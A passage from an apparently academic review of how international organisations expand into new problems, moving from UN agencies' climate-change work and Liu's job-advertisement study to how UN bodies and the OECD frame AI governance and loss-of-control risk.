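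Hall explains this by distinguishing two types of organisation. Normative organisations, which have a legal mandate to supervise a body of international law, hold to their core mandate and are slower to take up new issues. Functional organisations, which carry out projects and try to maximise their resources, take up new issues more readily. UNHCR is normative because it supervises the 1951 Refugee Convention. IOM is functional. Over 90 per cent of its money is tied to particular projects, and its constitution is broad enough to let it help anyone "in need of international migration services".

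The typology fits these two agencies, but it does not distinguish an organisation's reluctance from that of its member states. Some UNHCR staff thought climate had little to do with their real work, but its head wanted to expand and governments stopped him. In her 2017 lecture *Climate Change, Migration and Displacement*, Hall attributed the failure mainly to states, which were nervous about guaranteeing rights to new groups of people. IOM worried them less because it provides services and rarely criticises them. UNDP is harder for the typology to explain, because its environmental policy reversed twice in about ten years while its type stayed the same. An organisation's type may determine how easily it can change but not when it tries to, which depends on its leaders.

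Goodwin-Gill and McAdam question whether UNHCR was going beyond its mandate. As early as 1973, the General Assembly had asked it to keep protecting some people outside its original remit, and later resolutions widened the group. On this view, states were refusing to formalise something UNHCR was already entitled to do. The study was written to advise UNHCR, and Switzerland, one of the two governments behind the Nansen Initiative, paid for it, so its audience was not neutral. Still, the legal history it cites is a reason to be cautious about treating a founding document as the whole of a mandate.

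### Bandwagoning and cooperation

*Climate Change Bandwagoning* (Jinnah 2011) defines bandwagoning as the strategic linking of other international regimes to climate politics. A regime is the set of rules and institutions that govern a subject, such as fisheries or human rights. Climate change had become so prominent that people working on forests, biodiversity, desertification and even security could gain by connecting their subjects to it. Conliffe (2011) studied an especially clear case, the UN convention against desertification. The convention had been largely ineffective, and linking it to climate change offered a chance to revive it.

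Cooperation requires organisations to adjust to one another, and sometimes one has to give up a task. But an agency can bandwagon on its own, by attaching itself to the climate negotiations without being asked to help and without changing much of what it does.

The same activity can be both cooperation and turf-seeking. In *A Catalyst for Cooperation*, Hall (2016) found that humanitarian agencies were remarkably well coordinated when they first approached the climate negotiations, and that they wrote joint submissions. IOM also used this joint work to attach its own subject to the climate regime, by pressing for the treaty text to recognise migration as a form of adaptation. When states accepted this at Cancún in 2010, supporters called it a victory because it seemed to open the way to adaptation money. IOM then found that it couldn't draw on the adaptation fund directly, so it formed a partnership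 with the Asian Development Bank to reach it.

Bandwagoning is not necessarily selfish or harmful. Chong and a co-author (2011) argued that people who want a strong response to climate change should make more use of human rights institutions, in which case the link between the two issues would serve climate goals. Motive and effect need separate evidence, because an agency that joins for the money may do useful work, and one that joins out of conviction may add demands to an overcrowded negotiation.

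### When expansion is sensible

Climate change affects refugees, migrants and poor countries, so some expansion of these agencies' mandates was reasonable. It is harder to decide how much expansion that link justifies, because almost every large problem affects almost every agency's area of work in some way. If a link were enough, an agency could claim almost any large problem as part of its mandate.

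One test of a mandate expansion is whether the agency can do something about the problem that others can't. When typhoons hit the Philippines in 2009, the government asked for international help and UNHCR led the work on protection. Overcrowded evacuation centres had increased the risk of sexual violence, children had lost their families, and people had lost their identity documents. UNHCR's staff knew these problems well from refugee camps. IOM's reforestation in Haiti is harder to defend on these grounds. A representative of one donor state told Hall that IOM was not especially good at this work but that "someone needs to do it", though the donor still declined to pay for it. The representative's argument would be fair if no forestry or development agency was available.

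Some agencies also appear to have taken up climate work because funding was available. UNDP's own evaluators complained in 2010 that its environmental staff were "going after available money" instead of spending core funds on work that suited its mandate. They thought that cutting emissions, whose benefits are largely global, fitted poorly with reducing poverty, and that adaptation fitted better. UNHCR used a European Union grant to develop guidance on moving communities out of danger, and several people told Goodwin-Gill and McAdam that the work had more to do with the available funding than with UNHCR's expertise.

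An agency that spends unrestricted money on a new problem gives better evidence that it takes the problem seriously. But this is a poor test of IOM's motives, because only about one per cent of its revenue in 2019 came from voluntary contributions it could spend freely. For an agency like that, the projects it turned down would be more informative.

Even a well-qualified agency may be right to refuse new work. Several governments feared that disaster work would take UNHCR's attention and money away from refugees, whom it was already struggling to help. Malloch-Brown made a similar judgement about UNDP, and the UN had a separate environment programme with more expertise. One can accept both objections and still think climate change matters to the people these agencies serve.

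### How far the precedent applies to AI

The agencies took up climate change after others had established that it was a problem. The IPCC predicted in its first report, in 1990, that millions of people could be displaced. The UN climate convention entered into force on 21 March 1994 (*Climate Change Displacement to Refuge*, 2010). UNHCR and IOM began to treat climate as a policy subject more than a decade later. UNDP moved earlier, but it began its first climate projects only after states had set up a fund for them.

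The agencies took up climate change after the science was settled, but UN bodies have taken up AI before that point. They had already spent years describing how their existing work applied to AI when the UN's scientific panel on AI published its first thematic brief in September 2026. AI also has no near-universal treaty with large funds attached. The lack of settled science gives an organisation more freedom to define the problem in terms that suit it, but the lack of dedicated money means it has less to gain from doing so. We can't tell from the climate case which of these matters more, because the agencies had both the science and, increasingly, the money.

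The climate case shows that officials can begin work on a new problem before states authorise it, and that a change of leader can undo that work. It also gives good reason to distrust lists of AI projects until someone has checked when the projects began and what they were called at the time.

Hall's study provides much weaker support for the claim that expansion distorts the agenda. Hall asked how agencies changed and did not measure whether climate change got too much or too little attention. All three agencies concentrated on how warming would affect people they already served, and only UNDP did much about emissions, mostly with outside money. If AI followed a similar pattern, UN agencies would study job losses or discrimination and leave loss of control to others, but three agencies and one problem are not enough to predict that with any confidence.

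National AI safety institutes resemble UNHCR and IOM even less. They don't supervise a convention, as UNHCR does, or get most of their money from donors for specific projects, as IOM does. Guterres tried and failed to persuade dozens of governments to accept a wider role for UNHCR, whereas the head of a safety institute may need to persuade only one minister.

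## Which new problems an organisation takes up: the pull of powerful states

Hall's three cases can't show how often officials take up a new problem before governments ask them to, or why this happens in some organisations and not others. Liu studied that question across 234 international organisations, using a language model to sort their job advertisements by subject. The results are the most direct statistical evidence on which organisations moved into AI.

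Political scientists have long disagreed about how much control states have over international organisations. Some treat these organisations as instruments of their most powerful members. States created them, pay for them and choose their leaders, so on this view an organisation should change its work when its powerful members tell it to. Others, including Barnett and Finnemore, stress that officials have their own expertise and norms and will take up problems that fit them. The first view has trouble explaining why American officials have had to tell the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to do less, and the second has trouble explaining why development banks with similar mandates gave climate change such different amounts of attention.

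In an October 2025 draft, Liu observed that expansion follows the priorities of powerful states, that senior officials start it, and that it sometimes goes further than those states will tolerate. Liu argued that state control explains one of these observations, autonomy explains two, and Liu's own theory explains all three. This comparison is a little unfair to the state-control school, many of whose members accept that agents, like Niskanen's bureaus, have aims of their own. A theory designed around three facts will also naturally fit them, so the statistical tests matter more.

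### Initiative from officials, direction from states

Liu's theory assumes that officials want secure jobs and promotion, and that they want to do work that matters. Both depend on whether the organisation's most powerful member state keeps paying attention to it, because that state can handle a problem through another organisation, an informal group or a bilateral deal instead. Senior officials therefore watch what the most powerful state is starting to care about and hire people to work on it. They leave a problem alone if that state is indifferent to it, and pull back if the state loses interest.

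Liu interviewed 14 people with experience of 11 organisations, half of them in senior positions. A former senior IMF official said that the Fund's management "tries to be the head of the turf" and its leaders "always need to be relevant". The IMF had come close to irrelevance in the 2000s, when few countries needed its loans, and its officials pushed into trade and oil, and later into climate and health. They could do this without a new mandate because the IMF may work on anything "macro-critical", meaning important to a country's economy as a whole. A former senior leader told Liu that the mandate had stayed the same while the definition of that term kept changing.

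An official at the International Labour Organization (ILO) described a senior colleague who was enthusiastic about climate work as "where the future lies, not these labor issues". Two ILO interviewees said that the United States kept warning the organisation off climate work unrelated to labour. So a leading state can care about climate change without wanting the ILO to work on it, but Liu's statistics measure only whether the state cares about the problem.

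The Caribbean Development Bank is a clearer case of a powerful member setting the direction. Many member states and the bank's own staff wanted more projects with private companies, but Canada was not interested, and a former senior employee said it was very difficult to get the subject onto the agenda. Canada did care about gender, and the bank came to do more work on it.

The Asian Development Bank now markets itself as the region's "Climate Bank" and has pledged half its lending to climate projects by 2030. Japan, which has long had great influence at the bank, uses it to support low-carbon technology on terms it likes, and might have struggled to do the same through the World Bank. This kind of expansion can suit both the bank's officials and a powerful state, so it is hard to say whose idea it was.

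### Job advertisements as evidence

Liu collected 630,500 job advertisements from official websites and recruitment platforms, covering 2007 to early 2024. Job advertisements have to describe the work applicants will do, whereas mandates record what states authorised and annual reports contain what an organisation wants people to know. Human resources officers told Liu that misleading advertisements lead to costly mismatches, and that internal rules hold staff to the advertised tasks. Department heads write most of the text. Member states approve budgets and staff numbers but rarely look at individual jobs.

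Job advertisements can show changes that formal documents don't. UNESCO's formal responsibility for education has not changed since its foundation, but the share of its advertised work that concerns education has fallen. Advertisements cover only new staff, but Liu argues that this matters less in international organisations than elsewhere, because contracts are short and the whole workforce soon resembles the new recruits.

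To sort the advertisements, Liu labelled 3,106 of them by hand, then used four-fifths of these to train RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned general English, and the rest to test it. Each job could have one or more of 27 labels, including environment, telecommunications and AI. A job with three labels counted as one-third of a job for each. Liu then averaged all the jobs an organisation advertised in a quarter, leaving out purely administrative work, to get the share of its work that goes to each subject.

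The model did well on most subjects but less well on AI. Every test advertisement it labelled as AI was about AI, but it found only 73 per cent of the advertisements about AI. Liu used the hand-labelled advertisements to work out how the model's errors would distort the main estimates, and corrected those estimates accordingly.

### How the comparison works

Suppose an organisation did more digital work after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT may not be the reason, because every organisation might have been hiring more digital staff by then. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by comparing the organisation with others that ChatGPT's release should not have affected. If the digital share of work rises from 10 to 30 per cent in organisations exposed to AI, and from 5 to 9 per cent in those remote from it, then 4 percentage points of the rise would probably have happened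 anyway. The estimated effect is the remaining 16 points.

Liu's version of this calculation is

Y<sub>it</sub> = α + β(Treated<sub>i</sub> × Post<sub>t</sub>) + γ<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

Y is the share of organisation i's work in quarter t that concerns the subject, and α is a constant. The term in brackets equals 1 for an exposed organisation after the event and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect, which is 16 points in the example. γ covers permanent differences between organisations, δ covers changes that affected all of them in a given quarter, and ε covers everything else.

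The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if the event had never happened. Nobody can observe that, so Liu checked whether they had moved in parallel over up to four earlier quarters, and found that the assumption generally held. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because very imprecise estimates would also fail to show a difference. The scale on Liu's chart of the climate check runs from −10 to 10, although a share of work cannot change by more than 1.

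For AI, the comparison group was 24 organisations whose work seemed remote from it, such as the UN's HIV/AIDS programme and the Interafrican Bureau for Animal Resources. Liu divided the exposed organisations by whether their leading state, meaning the member with the largest economy, had raised AI as a priority. Liu measured priority by how much more often that state mentioned AI in its annual speech to the UN General Assembly.

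### Expansion and retreat

Liu applied the same method to the run-up to the 2015 Paris Agreement and to Donald Trump's election in November 2016. After the election, the United States gave climate change less priority, although the problem had not gone away. The table gives the estimates in percentage points of advertised work.

| Event | Organisations | Number | Change in share of work | Statistically significant? |
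|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, 2022 | Leading state raised AI as a priority | 48 | +23.7 (AI and telecommunications) | Yes |
| ChatGPT's release, 2022 | Leading state did not | 73 | No clear change | No |
| Paris process, 2015 | Leading state raised climate as a priority | 43 | +27.5 (climate) | Yes |
| Paris process, 2015 | Leading state did not | 30 | No clear change | No |
| Trump's election, 2016 | US-led development organisations | 11 | −26.1 (climate) | Yes |
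| Trump's election, 2016 | All US-led organisations | 38 | −8.6 (climate) | No |

As Liu predicted, when organisations faced the same new problem at the same time, only those whose leading state cared about it changed their hiring. This also complicates Hall's distinction between normative and functional organisations, because development banks are all functional but still behaved differently from one another.

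Both climate results depend on small groups of organisations. For Paris, the comparison group had only four members, including a cancer research agency and a commission that looks for missing persons. The retreat after 2016 is clear only among 11 development organisations. Liu had a reason to look at these separately, since they had expanded most into climate and so had the most to cut. But one of the 11 is the Asian Development Bank, which counts as US-led because the American economy is larger than Japan's.

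The size of the effects also depends on how Liu decided which state leads each organisation. The October draft used the location of headquarters, voting shares and the largest donors. It put the rise in climate work at 55 points, twice the later figure, and the American retreat at 35.5 points across seven organisations. It also listed the Caribbean Development Bank and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, among the organisations whose leading states had raised climate as a priority, whereas the 2026 version lists them among those whose leading states had not. The direction of the results stayed the same, but the exact numbers are less reliable.

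### How much of the AI result is about AI

The 23.7-point rise combines AI with telecommunications, a category that also covers the internet and postal services. Liu merged them because there were too few AI jobs to analyse alone, and because governments might respond to AI with broader digital rules that don't mention it. Even at its recent peak, AI made up only about 0.15 per cent of advertised work across all organisations, or about 0.2 per cent after allowing for the AI jobs that the model missed. Unless AI jobs were heavily concentrated in the 48 organisations that expanded, nearly all of the rise must have come from other digital work.

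Those 48 are nearly all European, and most are bodies of the EU. They include the European Banking Authority, the European Medicines Agency and the EU's agencies for railways, fisheries control and cybersecurity. Something that affected EU bodies in particular, such as the AI Act the EU was negotiating at the time, could therefore produce the same result. Liu removed the European Commission, which runs the EU's formal work on AI, and found the same effect, but the other agencies carry out EU law too, so the Act could also have affected them. Many of them are also small, so a few job adverts can change their scores a lot. An agency that advertises four jobs in a quarter, one of them on internet policy, scores 25 per cent.

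Liu also made exceptions by hand for the United States, China and Indonesia. All three had mentioned AI in their speeches, but Liu classed them as states that had not made its international governance a priority, because the United States preferred domestic and voluntary approaches, China would accept governance only through the UN, and Indonesia was mainly interested in redistribution to developing countries. The American exception matters most because the United States has the largest economy in almost every organisation it belongs to. Classing it this way put the World Bank, the IMF and most of the UN system in the low-priority group. If Liu had followed the speeches alone, those organisations would have been in the high-priority group, and the contrast between the groups would probably have been smaller.

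The exception is defensible for the United States in 2022, but less so by March 2024, when American diplomats led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. It is harder to defend for China, because a state that wants AI governed only through the UN should make UN agencies more eager to work on it.

Taking the largest economy as the leading state also gives a doubtful result at the Caribbean Development Bank. By that measure the leading state is China, which is a member, but Liu's interviewee described a bank that followed Canada. Liu found that AI-related expansion was stronger where the leading state's economy was much larger than those of the next few members. But most of the 48 organisations share the same EU members, so the ratio between these economies hardly varies among them, and the finding must depend on a few unusual cases.

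Without the comparison group, Liu estimated a jump of 21.4 points after ChatGPT's release, with a standard error of 11.9. Leaving out the first quarter cut the estimate to 10.7 points with a standard error of 8.9, which is not distinguishable from no change. The result is in the expected direction but fragile.

The ITU and UNESCO lead the UN's work on AI, yet both are in the group that showed no expansion. The study's design may explain this. The ITU already worked mostly on telecommunications, so its share had little room to rise, and it arguably should not have been in a comparison meant for organisations new to the subject. UNESCO's members had adopted its ethics recommendation in 2021, so it looks inactive in a study of what changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

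Liu's data have only one label for AI, which is their most serious limitation for studying which AI risks get attention. A lawyer who studies discrimination by welfare algorithms and an engineer who studies whether people could lose control of AI agents would count the same. The data can show that an organisation has taken up AI, but not whether it has taken up near-term harms, catastrophic misuse or loss of control. There are few enough AI advertisements that a researcher could read them all to find out.

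### Who moved first

States might have ordered the change themselves, so even a perfect match between hiring and state priorities would not settle the dispute. Liu tested this possibility by comparing 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, which are gifts that a state restricts to a particular purpose, with the job advertisements of 90 organisations. If states were directing the expansion, climate money should arrive before climate jobs. But more climate money in one year did not predict more climate work one, two or three years later. In the October draft, Liu also showed eight organisations, including the World Bank and the African Development Bank, in which climate hiring rose first and climate money followed.

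This makes it unlikely that officials were simply responding to funding, but it does not rule out other kinds of instruction. A powerful state can speak to the head of an organisation in private, argue its case on the board or help choose the next leader, and none of this appears in funding records. Hall had the same difficulty with UNDP.

The evidence that officials took the initiative also comes almost entirely from climate work. The funding test covers only climate. The interviewees knew 11 organisations, including the IMF, the ILO and the World Bank, but none of these is among the 48 that expanded into AI and telecommunications. For those 48, Liu shows that hiring changed where the leading state cared about AI, but not that officials acted before anyone told them to. An EU agency that hired digital specialists because a new law required it to would show the same change in hiring.

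The interviews suggest a division of labour inside organisations. A World Bank economist told Liu that junior staff have some freedom to explore what interests them, while managers filter the proposals according to what powerful members want and then lobby for support. Some lower-level staff reported feeling little political pressure, so someone who interviewed only staff at that level might conclude that the organisation followed its own expertise.

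### Where states draw the line

Officials' initiative makes little difference unless they go further than powerful states want. American complaints about the IMF suggest that they do.

In September 2023 the complaint came from an administration that favoured action on climate change. In *Remarks at the Center for Global Development on the IMF*, Shambaugh, the US Treasury's under secretary for international affairs, said the IMF "should not be experts on climate issues" and should rely on the World Bank and others for such knowledge. He supported the IMF's lending to countries whose finances were under strain from climate risks, through its Resilience and Sustainability Trust, and said the administration wanted Congress to authorise $21 billion in loans for that trust and another for poor countries. But he objected to the IMF building up expertise that another organisation already had. This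 is the clearest sign that IMF officials had overreached, because the leading member state shared their concern about climate change and still wanted them to do less.

The limit on what the IMF could do changed with the American government. The next administration objected to the subject itself. *Scott Bessent says the World Bank and IMF need a total overhaul* (Botros, 2025) quoted the new Treasury secretary as saying that "mission creep" had knocked both institutions off course. Reuters (2025) reported that he counted climate change among their vanity projects. By October 2026, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), he thought the IMF was "making progress at getting back to basics" but still had lower-value work to cut, such as the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which Shambaugh had wanted Congress to support.

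Liu predicts that an organisation's work contracts when the leading state turns away. The World Bank's climate finance is weak evidence against this. It reached about $48 billion in the 2026 financial year, nearly double the level of five years earlier, according to the Center for Global Development's *Climate at the IMF and World Bank*. But a total can fall for a year and still be far higher than it was five years ago, and banks plan loans long before they count them. Liu measured new jobs, which managers can change much faster.

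New subjects also partly displace old ones within an organisation, because staff numbers grow slowly. Liu found that they grow by only about 3 per cent a year across the UN system. One IMF official complained that new climate economists were "blocking the hiring pipeline" for traditional macroeconomists. An organisation that pursues a powerful state's latest concern may therefore neglect the work its other members joined it for.

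On Liu's account, organisations seek turf on their own initiative, but their principals steer them towards particular problems. If this holds for AI, the risks that several organisations compete for should be the ones that worry powerful states. A risk that worries none of those states may go unclaimed, even if an organisation has the skills to deal with it. The resulting gaps would reflect the concerns of a few governments more than the habits of officials.

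Liu suggests that domestic agencies may behave in the same way, especially when an issue appears suddenly and involves several departments' responsibilities, but has not tested this. A national safety institute would be easier to study in one respect, because its principal is known. But the records will usually look the same whether an official correctly guessed what the minister wanted or was told.

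Competence may still matter once an organisation has decided to work on AI. If a government cares about AI in general, officials can choose which part of the subject to emphasise and describe it in terms of what their organisation already does.

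## Framing: how UN agencies describe AI in terms of their own work

After an organisation takes up AI, its officials must decide what sort of problem it is. They may frame it to fit the organisation's competence by stressing the causes and remedies it already knows how to deal with. A telecommunications body that does this will treat AI largely as a matter of networks, and an education body largely as a matter of teaching.

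Ordinary specialisation and framing can produce similar documents. A labour agency that studies AI's effect on jobs is doing what its members pay it to do, and its staff need not think that AI affects only jobs. It would be framing if it presented jobs as the whole issue, much as a cardiologist would be if she told a patient that the heart explained every symptom. The difference shows in what an organisation writes about AI as a whole, and in whether it says who else should deal with the risks it leaves out, as a specialist usually will.

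### Four agencies and their versions of AI

The ITU's member states set its programme every four years at a Plenipotentiary Conference, and the latest one ended in Doha in November 2026. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that delegates agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies". They also agreed to support AI standards that make communications technology more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI.

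The ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, had opened the conference in similar terms. She said that countries facing the opportunities and challenges of AI should cooperate to close the digital divide, and that about 2 billion people were still offline, according to a Chinese-language report of her speech, *国际电联秘书长呼吁共建普惠性数字未来* (汪, 2026). Xinhua's English report, *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026), covered connectivity and resilient networks without mentioning AI, so 汪 may have linked AI to the digital divide more closely than she did. The ITU also launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge with the presidency of the COP31 climate summit. O'Grady, in *ITU and COP31 launch effort to advance climate-conscious AI*, describes the pledge as an effort to align AI innovation with climate action.

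UNESCO bases its AI work on its 2021 ethics recommendation. Its main programme is a readiness assessment, in which a government reviews its laws, economy, education system and infrastructure and then writes or revises its AI strategy. *AI Governance Beyond 2025*, a student report from the Geneva Graduate Institute (Goel, Nilkanth and Singh, 2025), also lists an observatory, a research lab and a network called Women4Ethical AI.

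Goel and colleagues found that the ILO has an observatory on AI and work. It studies digital labour platforms and algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or rate people's work. In 2024, the UN human rights office issued guidelines on assessing how an AI system affects human rights.

The ITU's entries in the table reflect the 2026 conference. The rest come from Goel and colleagues and from the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's 2024 white paper on AI governance.

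| Agency | Founding competence | AI risks it names | Remedy it proposes | Programme it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU (1865) | Communications networks and radio spectrum | Insecure or incompatible systems, people and countries without access | Technical standards, skills, wider internet access | AI standards, the AI for Good summit |
| UNESCO (1945) | Education, science and culture | Bias, harm to rights and dignity, too few women designing AI | Ethical principles written into national policy | Readiness assessments, ethics observatory |
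| ILO (1919) | Labour standards | Job loss, management by software, poor conditions on digital platforms | International labour standards | Observatory on AI and work |
| Human rights office (1993) | Human rights law | Discrimination, loss of privacy, limits on free expression | Assessing effects on rights throughout a system's life | Guidelines on impact assessment |

In every row of the table, the risk closely matches the agency's competence. This match isn't circular, because all four competences predate the agencies' interest in AI. Neither catastrophic misuse nor loss of control appears in the table.

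But the match alone doesn't show framing. The ILO seems to be specialising, since it studies AI at work and makes no claim about AI in general. So does the human rights office, whose guidelines deal with one kind of effect. UNESCO claims more, since the white paper it helped to lead calls UNESCO's recommendation a comprehensive framework for the ethical governance of AI, from research to the disassembly of old systems. A government that accepts this description accepts that AI is chiefly a question of ethics. The ITU is somewhere in between. Its conference was only setting the ITU's own programme, but the ITU's head, if the Chinese report is accurate, offered the digital divide as an answer to AI's challenges generally.

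Goel and colleagues explain this framing without assuming that agencies want turf. They argue that organisations such as the ITU, UNDP and the IMF added AI to their existing mandates, with little change to their internal structures, because routines and past commitments make it hard to do anything else. They also found that AI expertise is widely lacking inside UN agencies. Staff who know little about AI may describe it in familiar terms because they have no others. The study included only three interviews, but its explanation is plausible and fits everything in the table.

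When somebody proposes a new body to do similar work, an agency acting out of habit has no particular reason to object, but one guarding its turf does. The negotiations of 2023 and 2024 provided a way to test for this difference.

### How the 2024 white paper treated existential risk

The white paper was the agencies' collective statement on AI governance. Its opening summary gave existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, as one reason the subject had become newly important. The agencies wrote that AI was developing fast and that many world leaders had voiced concern about such risks.

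The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination wrote in the eighth of its nine specific recommendations, under the heading of foresight, that "further deliberations are needed" on whether the UN system can play a role in addressing existential risks and complex AI-driven attacks on state assets. It didn't propose a body to hold these deliberations or a date for them.

An annex describes ten major risks, including opaque systems, bias in data, the concentration of market power, job loss, and the use of energy and water. Malicious use and large cyberattacks come up within broader entries. Loss of control has no separate entry, though the one on opacity calls for human oversight. Many people who signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments feared losing control of AI. The agencies cite the letter in the entry on the AI divide between countries, where they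 observe that calls for a pause had not slowed the growth of AI applications.

The agencies also surveyed 57 UN entities, and 45 replied. Most respondents put data bias, discrimination and the widening digital divide among the top three risks for the UN to address. False information, hasty deployment and cybersecurity came next. Nearly all respondents wanted the UN to prioritize building the capacity of public administrations, a service many of them already provide.

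The survey asked which risks the UN should prioritise, not which were worst, so this is weaker evidence of framing than it seems. Someone at the World Food Programme could be very worried about losing control of AI and still think the UN would do more good by working on bias. The respondents also included the Universal Postal Union and UN Tourism, which can't reasonably be expected to have a plan to contain an autonomous AI system. The survey is misleading only if readers take it as a ranking of AI's dangers.

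On institutions, the paper concluded that new efforts should build on existing UN initiatives. The agencies acknowledged that some experts wanted new mechanisms, but replied that the UN system was "ready to be leveraged". To support this, they listed over 50 laws and other instruments that applied to AI or could be extended to it. Some are obviously relevant, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which the UN's disarmament office put forward and which bears on catastrophic misuse. Others have only a tenuous connection to AI, such as the 1944 convention on civil aviation, the Berne Convention on copyright and the programme of action of a conference on population.

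The agencies stated that they did not intend to assess the quality of these instruments, which undermines their conclusion that the instruments provide a strong foundation. Their own analysis also found weaknesses, including the lack of an internationally coordinated system of redress for people harmed by AI. They saw a case for minimum safety standards and certification, especially for high-risk systems, and suggested learning from the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

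The white paper therefore falls between specialisation and framing. It acknowledges that existential risk was an open question for the UN, which suggests no intent to hide it. But it reaches a general conclusion about how to govern AI while leaving that question for later, and it does not say who should take it up if the UN does not. This is partly because its instructions were to examine existing institutions and rules.

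### The contest over the Global Digital Compact

The white paper also contributed to a debate about new institutions. The agencies wrote it partly for an advisory body that was considering what the UN should do about AI, and they shared their early findings with its co-chairs in December 2023. By then, UN headquarters was preparing the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among member states on principles for digital technology.

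Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, described how the dispute developed. In 2022 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the former Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill as his technology envoy, to lead work on the compact and persuade governments that the UN had a critical role in governing AI. In summer 2023 Guterres suggested an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and that October he set up the advisory body, with about 38 experts.

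On 25 March 2024 the advisory body presented its proposals to member states. It wanted a scientific panel that would report every six months and warn of risks early, an annual meeting on governance, a forum outside the UN for harmonising standards, and a partnership to share technology with developing countries. It also wanted a global fund, starting with $10 billion, and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. It had decided that an agency like the IAEA would be premature.

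Lynch called the result a "turf war". According to diplomats he did not name, the ITU and UNESCO argued that they already did what the envoy was proposing. Their argument had some merit, since the ITU held a large annual forum on AI and UNESCO was helping governments apply its ethical guidelines. A new office in New York could easily have duplicated some of this work.

The argument was much weaker for the scientific panel. In its white paper, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination had listed scientific assessment among the AI governance functions where it saw gaps, and the ITU and UNESCO had led the group that wrote the paper. If the diplomats reported the agencies' position accurately, the two agencies were claiming to do work already that their own analysis had found was only partly being done. This is better evidence of turf-seeking than anything in the table of programmes, because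 habit would not have made them object to a newcomer. But it depends on anonymous sources, and the agencies may have been objecting mainly to the new office.

The United States sided with the agencies for its own reasons. In April 2024 it told other governments, in a confidential paper that Lynch obtained, that any new panels, funds or mechanisms were premature and that existing agencies should look at AI within their own fields. It suggested, for example, that the Food and Agriculture Organization could consider how AI might improve food security, and that the World Meteorological Organization could consider how AI affects weather and climate forecasting. It also mentioned that UNDP, UNESCO and the ITU were already exploring how AI could help development.

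Under this arrangement, every agency would keep its turf and none would have to compete with a new body. But no agency would be responsible for risks that don't belong to a particular field. For example, an agency can study how AI is used in food or weather without asking whether people might lose control of the technology.

UN officials did not write that paper, however, so the gap would have come from a powerful member state. The United States had set up its own safety institute by then, so it was not indifferent to dangerous AI, but it did not accept that the UN should be at the centre of international work on AI. It favoured arrangements that gave companies and technical experts a say alongside governments, while China wanted the work to go mainly through the UN.

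The April draft of the compact kept the scientific panel but cut the fund's starting target to $100 million and put more emphasis on existing bodies, including the ITU. That summer the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and European governments still broke the "silence procedure", under which a text goes through unless someone objects. Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official writing for the think tank CEPA, said the AI proposals were part of the reason. She accused UN headquarters of a "power grab" and argued that the specialised agencies worked more openly. But she conceded that nobody knew why Guterres was pressing on, and her talk of empire building was speculation.

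Each side of the contest gained something. The advisory body's final report, in September 2024, still called for an AI office, a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund, and world leaders adopted the compact that month. Goel and colleagues recount that the compact gave the ITU, UNESCO, UNDP and the UN's trade and development body a formal role in carrying it out. In January 2025 a new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies replaced the envoy, with much the same tasks. Later that year the General Assembly created the scientific panel.

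The agencies failed to keep newcomers out but lost none of their programmes. The outcome shows how states can settle a turf dispute by adding institutions instead of choosing between them.

### The OECD claims the long-run risks

If agencies always framed AI to fit their existing competences, few would take up long-run risks. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, is an exception. Gill's office, which ran the advisory body's secretariat, had asked for comments on the body's interim report. That report divided international AI governance into 15 functions, and the OECD (2024) replied with a table showing what it was already doing or could do about each.

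One function was horizon scanning, which the advisory body described as reporting on risks that cross borders and could affect every country. The OECD answered that it had created an Expert Group on AI Futures in 2023 "explicitly to conduct horizon scanning" of such risks, and suggested that the UN could send a representative to the group. It also recommended coordinating with the international AI safety summits and the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the science by independent experts.

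Another function was emergency response, including "off-switches". An intergovernmental list is unlikely to come much closer to mentioning loss of control. The OECD wrote that its expert group was studying risks that might require such measures, and that it could eventually help draw up recommendations and frameworks for them.

The OECD claimed a more modest role in development. It told the UN that fair access to AI's benefits suited the UN's mandate and expertise, and described its own main function as a forum for expert analysis and sharing good practice. This division of labour was sensible, but it also left the OECD with the work it was best equipped to do.

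Turf thus gave the OECD a reason to draw attention to a risk that most UN agencies had left aside. The OECD's strength is running expert groups that write reports, and long-run risk suits that work well because such groups can study the future without data from deployed systems. The OECD offered to help write recommendations about off-switches but not to operate any, which fits the expectation that agencies will be keener to research loss of control than to take responsibility for it.

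The submission is still weak evidence about motive. The advisory body had set out the functions itself, and the OECD was answering a request for input. The OECD's expert group dated from 2023, before the request, so it was not created in response. Government delegates had also considered the text at two meetings. The case does show that an organisation seeking turf need not neglect long-run risks, and that whether it does depends on what it can already do.

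### Do agencies simply follow their members?

The main objection to the turf-seeking explanation is that UN agencies work for governments, and most governments want access to AI and help using it. On this view, the ITU talks about the digital divide because its members do, and it would study loss of control if they told it to.

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied how African governments present AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, covering ten countries and the African Union, and examined the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union. The documents were too few and too varied for automated text analysis, so they read each one in full and classified it by hand. They rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how specific they were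 about institutions.

All 14 strategies strongly emphasized development, but their attention to safety varied. Iluobe and Selvan rated it high in Nigeria and Morocco, low in six countries, including Egypt and Senegal, and in between for the other six. In the speeches and statements, they classed Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda as "Development Champions", countries that presented AI mainly as a source of growth and said little about risk.

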